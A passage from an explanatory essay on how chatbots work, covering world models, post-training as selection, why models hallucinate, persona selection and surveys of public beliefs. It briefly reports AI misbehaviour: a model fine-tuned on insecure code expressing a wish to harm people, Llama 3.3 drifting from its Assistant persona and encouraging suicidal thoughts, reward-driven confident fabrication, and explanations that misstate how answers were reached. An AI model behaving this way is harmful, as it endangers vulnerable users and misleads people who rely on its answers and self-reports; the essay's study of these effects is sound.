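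The networks in the taxi and orbit experiments were small, not chatbots, and each learned from a single kind of data. A chatbot's training text includes physics textbooks that state Newton's law. The experiments show that learning to predict does not always produce a model of the world, but they cannot tell us what a current language model has learned.

### Three tiers of understanding

Before the taxi reanalysis, Beckmann and Queloz had proposed three tiers of understanding to replace the question of whether language models understand anything. Conceptual understanding means having a feature that connects different appearances of the same thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. State-of-the-world understanding means connecting such features into facts and updating those facts when things change, as Othello-GPT does with its board. Principled understanding means having a general procedure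 that replaces a list of separate facts.

Their main example of principled understanding is a small network that learned to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 hours. On this clock 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 goes once round and leaves 13. At first the network memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it suddenly got almost all the new sums right. Researchers found that it had learned to treat each number as an angle and to combine the angles with rules from trigonometry, such as

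cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Rotating past a full circle leads back to the start, so the network did not need a separate step to find the remainder. The method was general and worked on sums that were not in the network's training data.

The lower two tiers correspond roughly to a world model in the weak sense. Principled understanding is closer to the strong sense, but the clock network's principle covered only one kind of sum. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that large language models usually combine many partial methods, as Claude did with 36 + 59. They cite critics who say this patchwork isn't understanding, because understanding means covering many facts with few principles. Beckmann and Queloz answer that people need simple principles because their working memory is small, and that a network has no such limit.

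That is a fair point about the word "understanding", but it does not answer a more practical objection. Millière and Buckner describe a sceptical position on which language models do well on problems that resemble their training examples and become unreliable elsewhere. A sceptic of this kind can accept every result from Othello-GPT and still hold this view, because many local rules may give the right answers in familiar situations and fail in a new one, where a single correct principle would still hold.

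The evidence for this position is partly out of date. Millière and Buckner mention models that fail on altered versions of the trick question about a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers, but the new mathematics described in the previous section is hard to explain as a blend of familiar examples. The objection still has some force as a warning that success on one task may not carry over to another. The claim that the network contains only word statistics is much less convincing, because the interventions on Othello-GPT and Claude contradict it.

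### Transfer, consistency and explanations

People who think a language model contains a world model will expect a chatbot that handles one problem to handle others that depend on the same facts. Some evidence supports this. When Vafa, Chang and colleagues retrained several Othello networks on new questions, such as which colour had more discs, the networks that relied more on the true board tended to do better. But transfer can fail completely even when a network's original predictions are near-perfect, as it did with their orbit network. Seeing a chatbot solve a textbook mechanics problem is therefore some reason to try it on an unusual one, though the answer still needs checking.

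The account also suggests that a chatbot will give consistent answers to different versions of a question. Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested this with puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 on this test. Like GPT-4's cipher scores, this figure is now mainly of historical interest.

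Other work suggests how such inconsistency can arise. Beckmann and Queloz cite research that found a circuit for valid logical argument inside a language model, along with other mechanisms that could override it when the content was implausible. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "institutions" than one about apples being fruit. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas also mention a 2026 study in which language models formed a useful representation from the text in front of them but sometimes failed to use it. A model can therefore contain the right information and still give the wrong answer, so rephrasing the question is a sensible check.

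The least supported expectation is that a chatbot's explanation will describe how it reached its answer. The addition example is evidence against it, and so is a test in *LLMs have "mental" models* (Robertson and Wolff, 2025). Models were shown two pulley systems, one of which could not work because its parts were not connected. They correctly chose the working system as the one with the greater mechanical advantage 84% of the time, but their explanations did not account for the missing connections and described both systems as if they worked. Millière and Buckner report a similar problem in reasoning models, where the validity of the intermediate steps they write out can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct.

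An explanation can still be useful if the reader can check it without trusting the chatbot. A valid proof establishes its result however the network found it, and a reader can look up a cited court case. But if a chatbot writes "I compared all the options and this one was safest," the reader can't tell from the text alone whether the comparison took place.

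## Is a language model filtered sampling from human writing?

The filtered-sampling account mainly describes where a model's answers come from and what decides which of them a user sees, rather than what the network has learned. How well the selection works depends on what each step can detect. An unreliable model can be made useful if a check picks out its correct answers, but raters who only recognise confident prose can make it worse.

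### A catalogue of other people's writing

In a 2025 paper in Science, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that large models are a cultural and social technology, which lets people use information that others have accumulated, and that people should stop treating them mainly as intelligent agents. Shalizi, a statistician, expands on this in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), a post on his blog Three-Toed Sloth. In his account, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is, in effect, dealing with the people who wrote thousands of earlier letters. The people who wrote job-hunting handbooks and the workers who rated the model's answers during training also influence the result.

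Shalizi compares a language model to a library's card catalogue, which also connected readers with other people's thinking. But a card leads to an actual book, whereas a language model smooths over its sources by treating similar contexts alike. This lets it respond to a question nobody has asked before, and also means that its answer may not appear in any source.

He also denies that these models reason or plan. The human origin of their material doesn't establish this, since most of what an engineer knows also comes from other people. The new mathematics and internal game boards described in earlier sections are also evidence against his claim. The cultural-technology view is more convincing about whose work a chatbot draws on than about what the chatbot can do with it.

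### Choosing the text and trimming the odds

Selection starts with the training data. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of shaping that data, using small models trained on 500 billion tokens. A classifier rated every document for harmfulness, and the harmful ones made up 5.5% of the text. One model learned nothing from those documents. For other models, the researchers kept the harmful documents but inserted short first-person comments that judged the content against a list of principles. They added similar comments to an equal amount of harmless text.

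After identical post-training, the models trained with comments were better than the filtered one at resisting attempts to trick them into harmful answers. Those trained with the comments from the start also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the filtered model favoured learning and creativity. The models were far smaller than commercial ones, but the result suggests that "filtering" is too narrow a word, because developers can also change a model by adding to its training data.

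Another selection happens each time the model draws a token. For example, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a "top-p" setting of 0.95 in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. This setting keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 95% and discards the rest. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, Canberra had 78%, Sydney 20% and Melbourne 2%. The setting would remove Melbourne and leave Canberra with about 80% and Sydney with about 20%. It removes unlikely tokens whether or not they are true.

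The safety filters on finished replies look for dangerous or offensive content, so an invented birthday passes through without trouble.

### When raters cannot spot the error

Post-training does more of the selecting, because it changes the model's probabilities themselves. Suppose developers reward good answers but also penalise the model for moving away from its original probabilities. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best balance between the two is

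p_new(y) = p_old(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A small β lets the rewards change a great deal, and a large one keeps the model close to where it started. Real training only approximates this, and some developers leave the penalty out.

Suppose a model gives a fluent but wrong answer to a history question with probability 0.5, the right answer with probability 0.3, and "I don't know" with probability 0.2. The raters can't tell which answer is right, so they give both a reward of 1 and "I don't know" a reward of 0. With β = 1, this multiplies each answer's probability by e, or about 2.72, which gives 1.36 and 0.82, while "I don't know" stays at 0.2. Dividing by the total of 2.37 gives new probabilities of about 0.57, 0.34 and 0.08. The table compares this with two better ways of rewarding the same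 answers.

| | Before training | Raters reward any answer | Checker rewards only the right answer | Checker also deducts a point for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent but wrong | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Right | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| "I don't know" | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

With the raters who reward any answer, wrong answers still outnumber right ones by five to three, so the model has become no better at history, only less likely to output "I don't know". Even the checker that recognises the right answer makes "I don't know" rarer, because that response scores no higher than a wrong answer. Once a wrong answer loses a point, it becomes the least likely of the three responses.

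These numbers are invented, and training on human ratings has often reduced hallucinations in practice. But *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the general point that if rewards favour length and confidence over accuracy, training moves a model towards detailed fabrications.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the AI industry's own tests encourage guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

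Part of the problem comes from pre-training, and it would exist even if every training document were true. Any language model can double as a judge of whether a statement is valid, by accepting the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that, roughly,

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when judging

Spelling follows patterns, so a good model recognizes misspellings well and rarely makes them. Because birthdays follow no pattern, a model that has never seen a person's birthday can only guess whether a given date is right, and will be wrong about half the time. Doubling that rate gives an error rate close to 100% for generating such birthdays.

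As a rule of thumb, the theory also implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear once indicates how many others never appeared.

Later training could correct this by teaching the model to abstain. But developers compare models by their test scores, and most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a mistake or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that one gave partial credit for abstaining and nine gave none. On those nine, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining.

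*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in Nature, tested a simple remedy on four leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice, and the system withheld the answer if the model judged its two responses inconsistent. This reduced the number of mistakes, but also the number of correct answers. A chatbot that used the remedy would therefore fall in a ranking by accuracy, even though it misled fewer people.

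"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the scoring rule in each test question. For a confidence threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.75 a mistake loses 3 points, so a guess with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and abstaining is better. Careful systems would score better on tests under this proposal. It is harder to know whether companies would then train their models differently.

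Kalai and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that had a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, though it would be of little use. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, explains that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable, but that a model can abstain from those. People sometimes take this research to mean that hallucinations can never go away. *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (Salvaggio, 2026), for example, cites the 2025 paper for nearly the opposite of what it argues, that hallucinations are "mathematically impossible to eliminate".

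### A hundred attempts and a verifier

With a good enough check, selection can make an unreliable model reliable. Suppose a model solves a certain programming problem in 5% of its attempts. If it makes 100 independent attempts and a perfect verifier picks out any that work, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

or about 99.4%. The model is no better than before on any single attempt. It still fails about 95 times, but the verifier rejects the failures.

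The 5% has to apply to this particular problem. A model that always solves one problem in 20 and never solves the other 19 also has an average success rate of 5%, and it would still solve only one in 20 after 100 attempts at each.

The verifier matters even more. If it wrongly approves 2% of the failures, 100 attempts produce on average five correct solutions and about two incorrect ones that pass. On a harder problem, which the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, the incorrect solutions that pass outnumber the correct ones by about 20 to one. More attempts do not improve that ratio.

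Mathematics and programming have excellent verifiers, but even good software tests may miss something. Salvaggio imagines a household budget program with a fixed value that works for a single man but leads to overdraft fees for a single mother. For a biography or personal advice, the only verifier may be a knowledgeable person. Developers sometimes use another language model instead, but Kalai and colleagues note that such a grader may mark a confident wrong answer as correct.

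### Selecting a character

Post-training also selects a manner and a personality. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic note that human writing has many authors and characters. To predict it well, a network has to learn how different people, real and fictional, would continue a text. They propose that post-training then picks out and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On this view, a user is talking to something like a character in a story that the network is writing.

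Some otherwise puzzling experiments support this. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, and it also began to express a desire to harm people. The same training did not have this effect when the requests were explicitly for insecure code. This difference makes more sense if training changes which character the model plays as well as its coding habits, because a person who secretly puts flaws in code is probably malicious, while one who does so on request may just be following instructions. If training only adjusted coding habits, the wording of the request should have mattered much less.

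To find the Assistant inside three open models, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded the models' activations as the models played 275 roles. The activations differed mainly along one axis, with ghosts and bards at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other. The default Assistant was close to the consultants. One of the three models had a public base version, which showed nearly the same pattern, but it was reading text written by the post-trained version and did not have to produce the characters itself.

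Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant. In a simulated conversation with a user in distress, Llama 3.3 moved steadily away from the Assistant end and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within a normal range reduced the problem.

In the strictest version of the theory, post-training teaches nothing new. Each training example is only evidence about which character is speaking, and the network updates its predictions much as Bayes' rule would. Marks and colleagues think this is too strong. In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin. In one version, the user would pose a harmless probability problem if the coin landed heads and ask for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails"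 1%. Across many such tests, its base model showed no clear preference. Post-training had therefore changed the model's predictions even about what a user would write. Researchers have also found a small number of internal features that exist only in post-trained models.

### New abilities, or old ones made likelier?

If post-training only selects, a model can't do anything its base model couldn't. Yue and colleagues tested this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

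The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model given 128 attempts per problem solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart. The researchers also read the working for some of the hardest problems to check whether the base models had reached the right answers by luck. For 24 of the 25 hard problems that a base model solved on one test, at least one attempt had sound reasoning. They concluded that the training made good solutions more likely but did not create new ones. Training a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, called distillation, did extend the range of problems it could solve.

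Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute the inference. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, it is practically certain to solve it at least once in 256 attempts, the measure called pass@256. More training on that problem can't improve its pass@256, but it can make the model rely on a few methods and lose others. Average pass@256 can therefore fall even when the model learns to solve new problems. In their experiment, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, although a larger number became unsolvable. When they trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

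Other researchers have replied by trying to build new abilities deliberately. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 across three model families. But the method includes guidance from a teacher, so some of the new ability may have come from the teacher, as in distillation.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) instead argues that reinforcement learning can combine simple skills into complex ones that the base model lacked. This is plausible because improvements on individual steps compound. A model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right 60% of the time completes all ten in about 0.6% of attempts. If training raises each step to 95%, it completes all ten in about 60%. The model could already do each step some of the time, but to a user it would go from almost useless to fairly good. *When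 Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) treats it as unclear how far such training can teach completely new skills.

Recent evidence also supports the reweighting view. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changed a model's final output probabilities but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a middle view, that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a model can already do but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its abilities.

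That compromise fits the evidence best, and part of the remaining disagreement is about words. In the reweighting formula with β = 0.05, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's weight by about 485 million, so an answer's probability could rise from one in a billion to about one in three. This still counts as reweighting, but nobody would have found the answer by sampling the base model, so for practical purposes it is new. The formula leaves out how training would find such an answer. Training has to find an answer before it can reward it, which is why intermediate steps and teachers help so much.

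Most of these experiments also used small open models, so they provide little evidence about how much the largest companies' training adds. OpenAI's model solved an open mathematical problem, so "sampling from human writing" can't mean picking out a passage that somebody has already written.

### What gets past the filters

The filtered-sampling account makes it useful to ask what would have caught a mistake in a given answer. If the answer is a short program with good tests, the tests would have caught it. If it is the date of an obscure person's wedding, probably nothing would have, because the fact is rare in the training data and a rater would be unlikely to look it up. The account therefore predicts confident errors about rare facts, and work that passes its checks but fails at something they did not cover. It is less helpful for predicting mistakes inside the computation, such as the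 taxi network losing track of its position.

It also predicts that a chatbot will sometimes sound too much like the people whose writing it learned from. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that was running a vending-machine business and promised to deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

A popular misreading is that the filters hide a truer model, and that removing them would reveal what it really thinks. A well-known drawing shows a tentacled monster, a "shoggoth", behind a friendly mask. Marks and colleagues treat this as one end of a range. At the other end, the network is more like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. They are unsure which is closer to the truth. The conclusions of the forum post *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* also depend on how much of a model's behaviour the character explains.

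When the Assistant slips, the text that appears often reveals less than the drawing suggests. Claude Opus 4.6, given the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, continued with technical settings from a programmer's notebook file. In another test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, and the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", the usual goal of a rogue AI in stories. A strange reply to a trick prompt is more likely to be the model playing another character than admitting something true about itself. The Assistant also has a special status among the characters a model can play. Asvin G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, found that when one Llama model played a distinctive character, such as a pirate, and judged whether it had written a text, it still seemed to use the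 Assistant as its point of comparison.

The misreading is partly true, because post-training can remove useful information. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy more closely before reinforcement learning than after. But this match does not make a base model truthful, and according to Kalai and colleagues' theory, it is part of the reason the model makes up people's birthdays.

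The opposite misreading, that the filters have already removed the mistakes, is probably more dangerous for ordinary users. Safety filters do not check facts, and raters remove only the errors they notice, so the remaining errors tend to look right. An answer may sound careful and look tidy only because raters liked similar answers, and it can still contain a made-up citation.

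## What do people believe about how chatbots work?

The autocomplete, world-model and filtered-sampling accounts come from people who build, study or write about language models. Most other people seem to hold a simpler view. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 adults in the United States what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed their full published data. Nearly half (45%) thought the system was "looking up the exact answer in a database". Only 28% thought it was guessing which words should come next, based on patterns it had learned. Another 21% thought it was following a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background was writing each answer.

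With a database or a script, the answer exists before anyone asks the question. Two-thirds of respondents chose one or the other.

The survey also asked how AI systems learn to write. The most accurate answer, that they read huge amounts of text from books, websites and articles, was chosen by 39%. Another 33% thought programmers had written down rules for writing, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. Mishra reports that 61% got the question wrong, so the remaining 5% must also have answered wrongly, probably by choosing a fourth option that the analysis leaves out. Older people tended to choose the programmers' rules, which is how most software worked for most of their lives.

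More people knew where the system's knowledge comes from than how it answers. At least 11% of respondents must have said that it learned by reading text but not chosen next-word guessing as its method of answering. They may think the system keeps the text it has read and looks up answers there.

Respondents also had to say what it means when an AI "hallucinates". About half (51%) knew it means that the AI makes things up, 21% thought the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. Mishra concludes that half the public does not know that AI can make things up, but the question tests vocabulary as much as understanding. Someone may have noticed a chatbot inventing a restaurant without ever having heard the term "hallucinate" used for it.

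### Experience with chatbots

Regular users did no better than anyone else on the question about how chatbots answer: 27% chose next-word guessing and 44% chose the database. The survey's margin of error is 3.2 percentage points for the whole sample, but nearly 6 points (3.2/√0.3) for regular users if they are the 30% or so who used chatbots at least sometimes. They could be slightly better informed than the public as a whole, but not much. Frequent users did better on how AI learns. Non-users were ahead by 52% to 49% on the meaning of "hallucination", but that gap is too small to be meaningful.

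Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026). The most common uses were work and searching for information, which about four in ten adults did (Pew Research Center, 2026). People who mostly use a chatbot in place of a search engine could easily think it works like one.

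Other polls give higher figures, partly because they ask about something broader. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) describes a poll by the nonprofit Fathom in which nearly two-thirds of Americans said they used "AI" at least weekly. Not everyone takes "AI" to mean chatbots. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 29% of adults said chatbots were the first technology that came to mind when they thought of AI, and 8% said robots or science fiction.

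The choice of sample matters even more. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) found that 93% of their 2,002 British respondents had used a language model, but they cite a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC that put the figure at 58%. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies, and acknowledge that its members are probably more comfortable online than the general public. Two of the American studies below also used Prolific, so their participants probably know chatbots better than most people do.

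### How a forced choice can create a belief

The percentages for the four options in Searchlight's question about how chatbots answer add up to 100%, so the results contain no "don't know". Yet 42% of the respondents had never used a chatbot, and many of them had probably never wondered how one works. They still had to choose something, and a database was a sensible choice because search engines, library catalogues and banking websites all use one. Respondents like these may have formed the belief they reported only a few seconds earlier, while reading the options.

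The results limit how many respondents could have been guessing. If guessers chose evenly among all four answers, a quarter of them would have chosen the human writer. Only 6% of respondents chose that answer, so at most 4 × 6% = 24% could have been guessing this way. But many guessers would rule out the human writer as absurd and choose evenly among the other three answers. Since 21% chose the script, up to 3 × 21% = 63% could have been guessing that way. The table shows how many respondents would remain who really believed each answer.

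| | Survey result | If 24% guessed among all four answers | If 63% guessed among three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the answer in a database | 45% | 39% | 24% |
| Guesses the next words | 28% | 22% | 7% |
| Follows a prewritten script | 21% | 15% | 0% |
| A person writes it | 6% | 0% | 6% |
| No real belief | – | 24% | 63% |

The lookup account comes first in every column, so it is probably the most common belief among people who have a view of how chatbots work. Its true share is much less certain than "45%" suggests. People who guess also don't choose evenly among the answers, and if they pick the database more often because it sounds familiar, the share of firm believers could be below 24%.

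Some polls let people say they don't know. Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* reports a small American poll of 353 people, taken in September 2025, on whether their main AI assistant has intentions. Of the respondents, 47% said it probably or definitely doesn't, 37% said it does, and 16% were not sure. Without the "not sure" option, those 16% would have had to choose one of the other answers.

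### What people say in their own words

Open questions avoid this problem because they don't give people a list of options to take ideas from. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 13,000 Americans on Prolific between May 2023 and August 2024, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" The researchers removed answers that seemed to be written by ChatGPT, which left about 11,800. They then used software to group similar metaphors and merged the groups by hand into 20.

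The most common comparisons were with a tool such as a calculator (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). Another 5% compared AI to a library or encyclopaedia. One participant described "a librarian that can recite information about every book on the shelves". Search engines and libraries together make up about 14% of the metaphors, far below Searchlight's 45%.

The two figures are compatible, because a metaphor reveals only part of what a person thinks. Someone who compares AI to a personal assistant may also believe that it finds its answers in a database, and calling it a fairy godmother doesn't show how the person thinks it works. The question was also about AI in general, which includes image generators.

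Some of the metaphors also resemble the expert accounts. The brain is closest to the world-model account, and the mirror (4%) roughly matches the filtered-sampling account. One participant, for example, compared AI to an echo chamber because so much of what it says comes from what people have told it. At least one person gave the autocomplete account almost word for word ("Its a computer predicting the next word"), but too few did for it to become one of the 20 groups. Very few people seem to think of next-word prediction unprompted. This is a reason to doubt that 28% of Americans held that view before Searchlight's survey offered it to them, although the metaphors are older than the survey and public knowledge may have grown since.

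Over the 16 months, people compared AI less often to search engines and computers and more often to teachers, friends and assistants. The share of metaphors that made AI sound human rose by 34%. People who compared AI to a library, a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less. Cheng and colleagues point out that they cannot tell from their data whether the metaphors affect trust or trust affects the metaphors.

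*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) used focus groups to study laypeople's folk theories of chatbots. Participants built their theories from their own interpretations of terms such as "machine learning", their experiences with chatbots, and comparisons with familiar objects. The theories covered where chatbots get their knowledge, how they use it, what they are like, and what to expect of them. The comparisons could explain why the lookup account is popular, since for most people the familiar object that answers typed questions is a search engine.

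People also combine different explanations of how chatbots work. In *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024), four of 12 interviewees described ChatGPT as a tool that mines or scrapes data from the internet and also generates text with predictive algorithms. They would have had to choose one of these explanations to answer Searchlight's question. Another interviewee thought that all of ChatGPT's information came from what users typed in.

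People's beliefs may also depend on the product. *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) reports 21 interviews about chatbots that connect to other services. The interviewees had simpler and more consistent ideas about products such as ChatGPT, which connects mainly to other companies' services, than about Google's Gemini, which connects to Google's own.

Evidence from outside the United States is thinner, but the lookup account appears there too. For *Where Information Comes From*, CNTI, a research centre that studies news and technology, interviewed people in the United States and India who use chatbots every week and follow the news. One Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library" that picks up information people have stored. Others said chatbots collect data from "sources like Google and YouTube". Interviewees in both countries also talked about chatbots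 "thinking" and "reading", and often assumed that a chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to. CNTI gives no percentages, because such interviews can't show how common a belief is. *Error Imaginations*, a German pilot study with 24 part-time students, argues that lay users also form their own theories of how and why chatbots make mistakes.

### Do people think ChatGPT has a mind?

Talk of "thinking" suggests that many people may believe something much stronger than any of the four accounts. The University of Waterloo announced that two-thirds of the 300 American participants in a survey by the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming thought ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness. The website Futurism left out "some degree" and wrote that two-thirds "seem to erroneously believe that ChatGPT is conscious". Colombatto had encouraged that reading by saying in the announcement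 that AI consciousness was "already a reality" for most of the public.

The rating scale shows why this goes too far. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) used the same scale with 410 other Americans in the summer of 2024. A rating of 1 meant that ChatGPT clearly does not have conscious experiences, and 100 meant that it clearly does. The researchers counted any rating above 1 as allowing some possibility of consciousness, and 57% of participants gave such a rating. But the median was 6, so at least half of the participants put ChatGPT at or very near the bottom of the scale. The mean was 21.5. Without the 43% who answered 1, it works out at about 37, still well below the midpoint. Many of the people who answered above 1 were probably just declining to rule consciousness out.

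In the earlier survey, 33% chose the bottom of the scale, compared with 43% about 13 months later. The two studies differed slightly and had different participants, so these figures don't establish a trend. The earlier survey also found that people who used ChatGPT more gave it higher ratings for consciousness. Talking to it may make it seem more conscious, but people who already find it humanlike may also use it more.

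Participants in the later study rated ChatGPT much higher on intelligence than on feeling. Its average score was 59 out of 100 across ten abilities such as reasoning, planning and memory, and 12 across ten experiences such as fear, hope and pleasure. People who rated its intelligence higher took its advice more often in a general-knowledge quiz, but people who thought it more conscious did not.

An average of 59 suggests that many people think ChatGPT does more than string likely words together. It doesn't show whether they believe something like the world-model account, because two of the ten abilities were memory and "knowing", and someone who thinks of ChatGPT as an enormous database could rate it highly on both.

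British users also seem to find chatbots only somewhat humanlike. Enock and Margetts asked people who used chatbots at least weekly how human-like the interactions felt. About 45% said slightly, 36% moderately, 12% not at all and 5% completely. The question was about how a conversation feels, and someone can find a chat humanlike while believing the chatbot is a database. Across the full sample, trust in online search was higher than trust in chatbots on all six topics in the survey, including health, law and elections. So people don't treat the two as equally reliable, although many may think a chatbot works like a search engine.

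### How much of the lookup account is true?

The belief that chatbots look up their answers in a database is mostly false for a language model on its own. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes three places where a chatbot's information can be: the model's weights, the text the model is currently working from, and outside stores such as documents, user profiles and web pages. Only the outside stores resemble a database.

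Lin describes the weights as a lossy compression of the training text, meaning that training keeps some of the content and loses the rest. A model can repeat some famous passages and standard phrases word for word, so in a loose sense it has stored them. But it has no separate entry for each fact. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which a database would not have done.

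The lookup account is partly right when a chatbot uses web search. Lin cites a test in which retrieved text improved the factual accuracy of GPT-4, now an old model, by between 33% and 49%. But the word "exact" in Searchlight's option is still wrong, because the model writes the reply itself.

Many respondents may therefore have been describing something they had seen. By August 2025, search engines were showing AI-written summaries above their results, and for some people this may have been their only experience of a language model. The 21% who chose prewritten responses also had a real basis for their answer, because earlier chatbots followed fixed rules and scripts. People who have used customer-service bots have probably encountered one of these.

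The lookup account predicts outdated and missing information fairly well. CNTI's interviewees worried about both, and one had received the previous year's college football schedule. But the account gives no reason to expect an invented court case, because a database normally returns nothing when it lacks a case. Mishra argues that people who think a chatbot looks up verified facts will trust it too much. This is plausible, but the figures don't connect people's answers to what they trusted or checked.

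People who firmly believe that chatbots look up their answers may also overlook much of what chatbots can do. A database can't find the fault in a program someone wrote that morning, so they might never try a chatbot on a new problem like that. They might instead use it mainly for obscure facts, where it is often least reliable without a search. No survey described here tested this.

### Is next-word guessing the correct answer?

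Mishra counts next-word guessing as the correct answer to Searchlight's question. That answer is close to how a chatbot produces text, and it describes a model working without web search better than the other three options do.

Describing language models as next-token predictors becomes misleading when researchers treat it as a full explanation. Lin lists "just next-token predictors" as a misconception, alongside the idea that models merely memorise their training data. Lin thinks the phrase describes the mechanism accurately but explains too little about what a finished system can do. Searchlight's word "guessing" is more misleading because it suggests that the system has no good grounds for its answer.

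Someone who accepts the world-model account has no good option in this survey. They could choose next-word guessing as a description of the output, though they think it leaves out the important part, or reject it and choose something worse. An AI researcher and a person who thinks of ChatGPT as a fancy phone keyboard could both be in the 28%.

Researchers who study public beliefs often teach or assume the autocomplete account themselves. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) includes the script of an explanatory video that tells viewers language models "simply predict what word comes next". CNTI goes further and states that chatbots answer from patterns and algorithms, "not based on reasoning". This is disputed, and the new mathematics described earlier is strong evidence against it. Lin points out that "folk" in "folk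 theory" refers to the kind of explanation, whoever gives it, so an expert can also hold a folk theory by mistaking one true feature of a system for the whole of it.

Low scores on such quizzes therefore show that many people do not know how a language model produces text, but someone who picks the answer marked correct may still not understand chatbots well.

No survey seems to have offered the autocomplete, world-model and filtered-sampling accounts side by side, so nobody knows how many people hold each. A fairer survey would begin with an open question and then have people rate each account separately, because they can believe more than one. It would include a "don't know" option and separate questions about chatbots with and without web search.

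It could also ask people to predict what a chatbot will do. For example, if two people ask the same chatbot, without web search, for the birthday of a little-known scientist, will they get the same date? Someone who thinks the chatbot looks up answers in a database should say yes. Supporters of all three expert accounts would agree that the dates may well differ, so researchers can score the answers without first deciding which account is right.

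## Does knowing how a chatbot works make people check it more?

Nobody can check everything a chatbot writes, and checking many of its answers would be a waste of time. What people believe about how chatbots work can affect how likely they think a mistake is. But whether to check also depends on how serious a mistake would be and how good the check is.

### When is a check worth the time?

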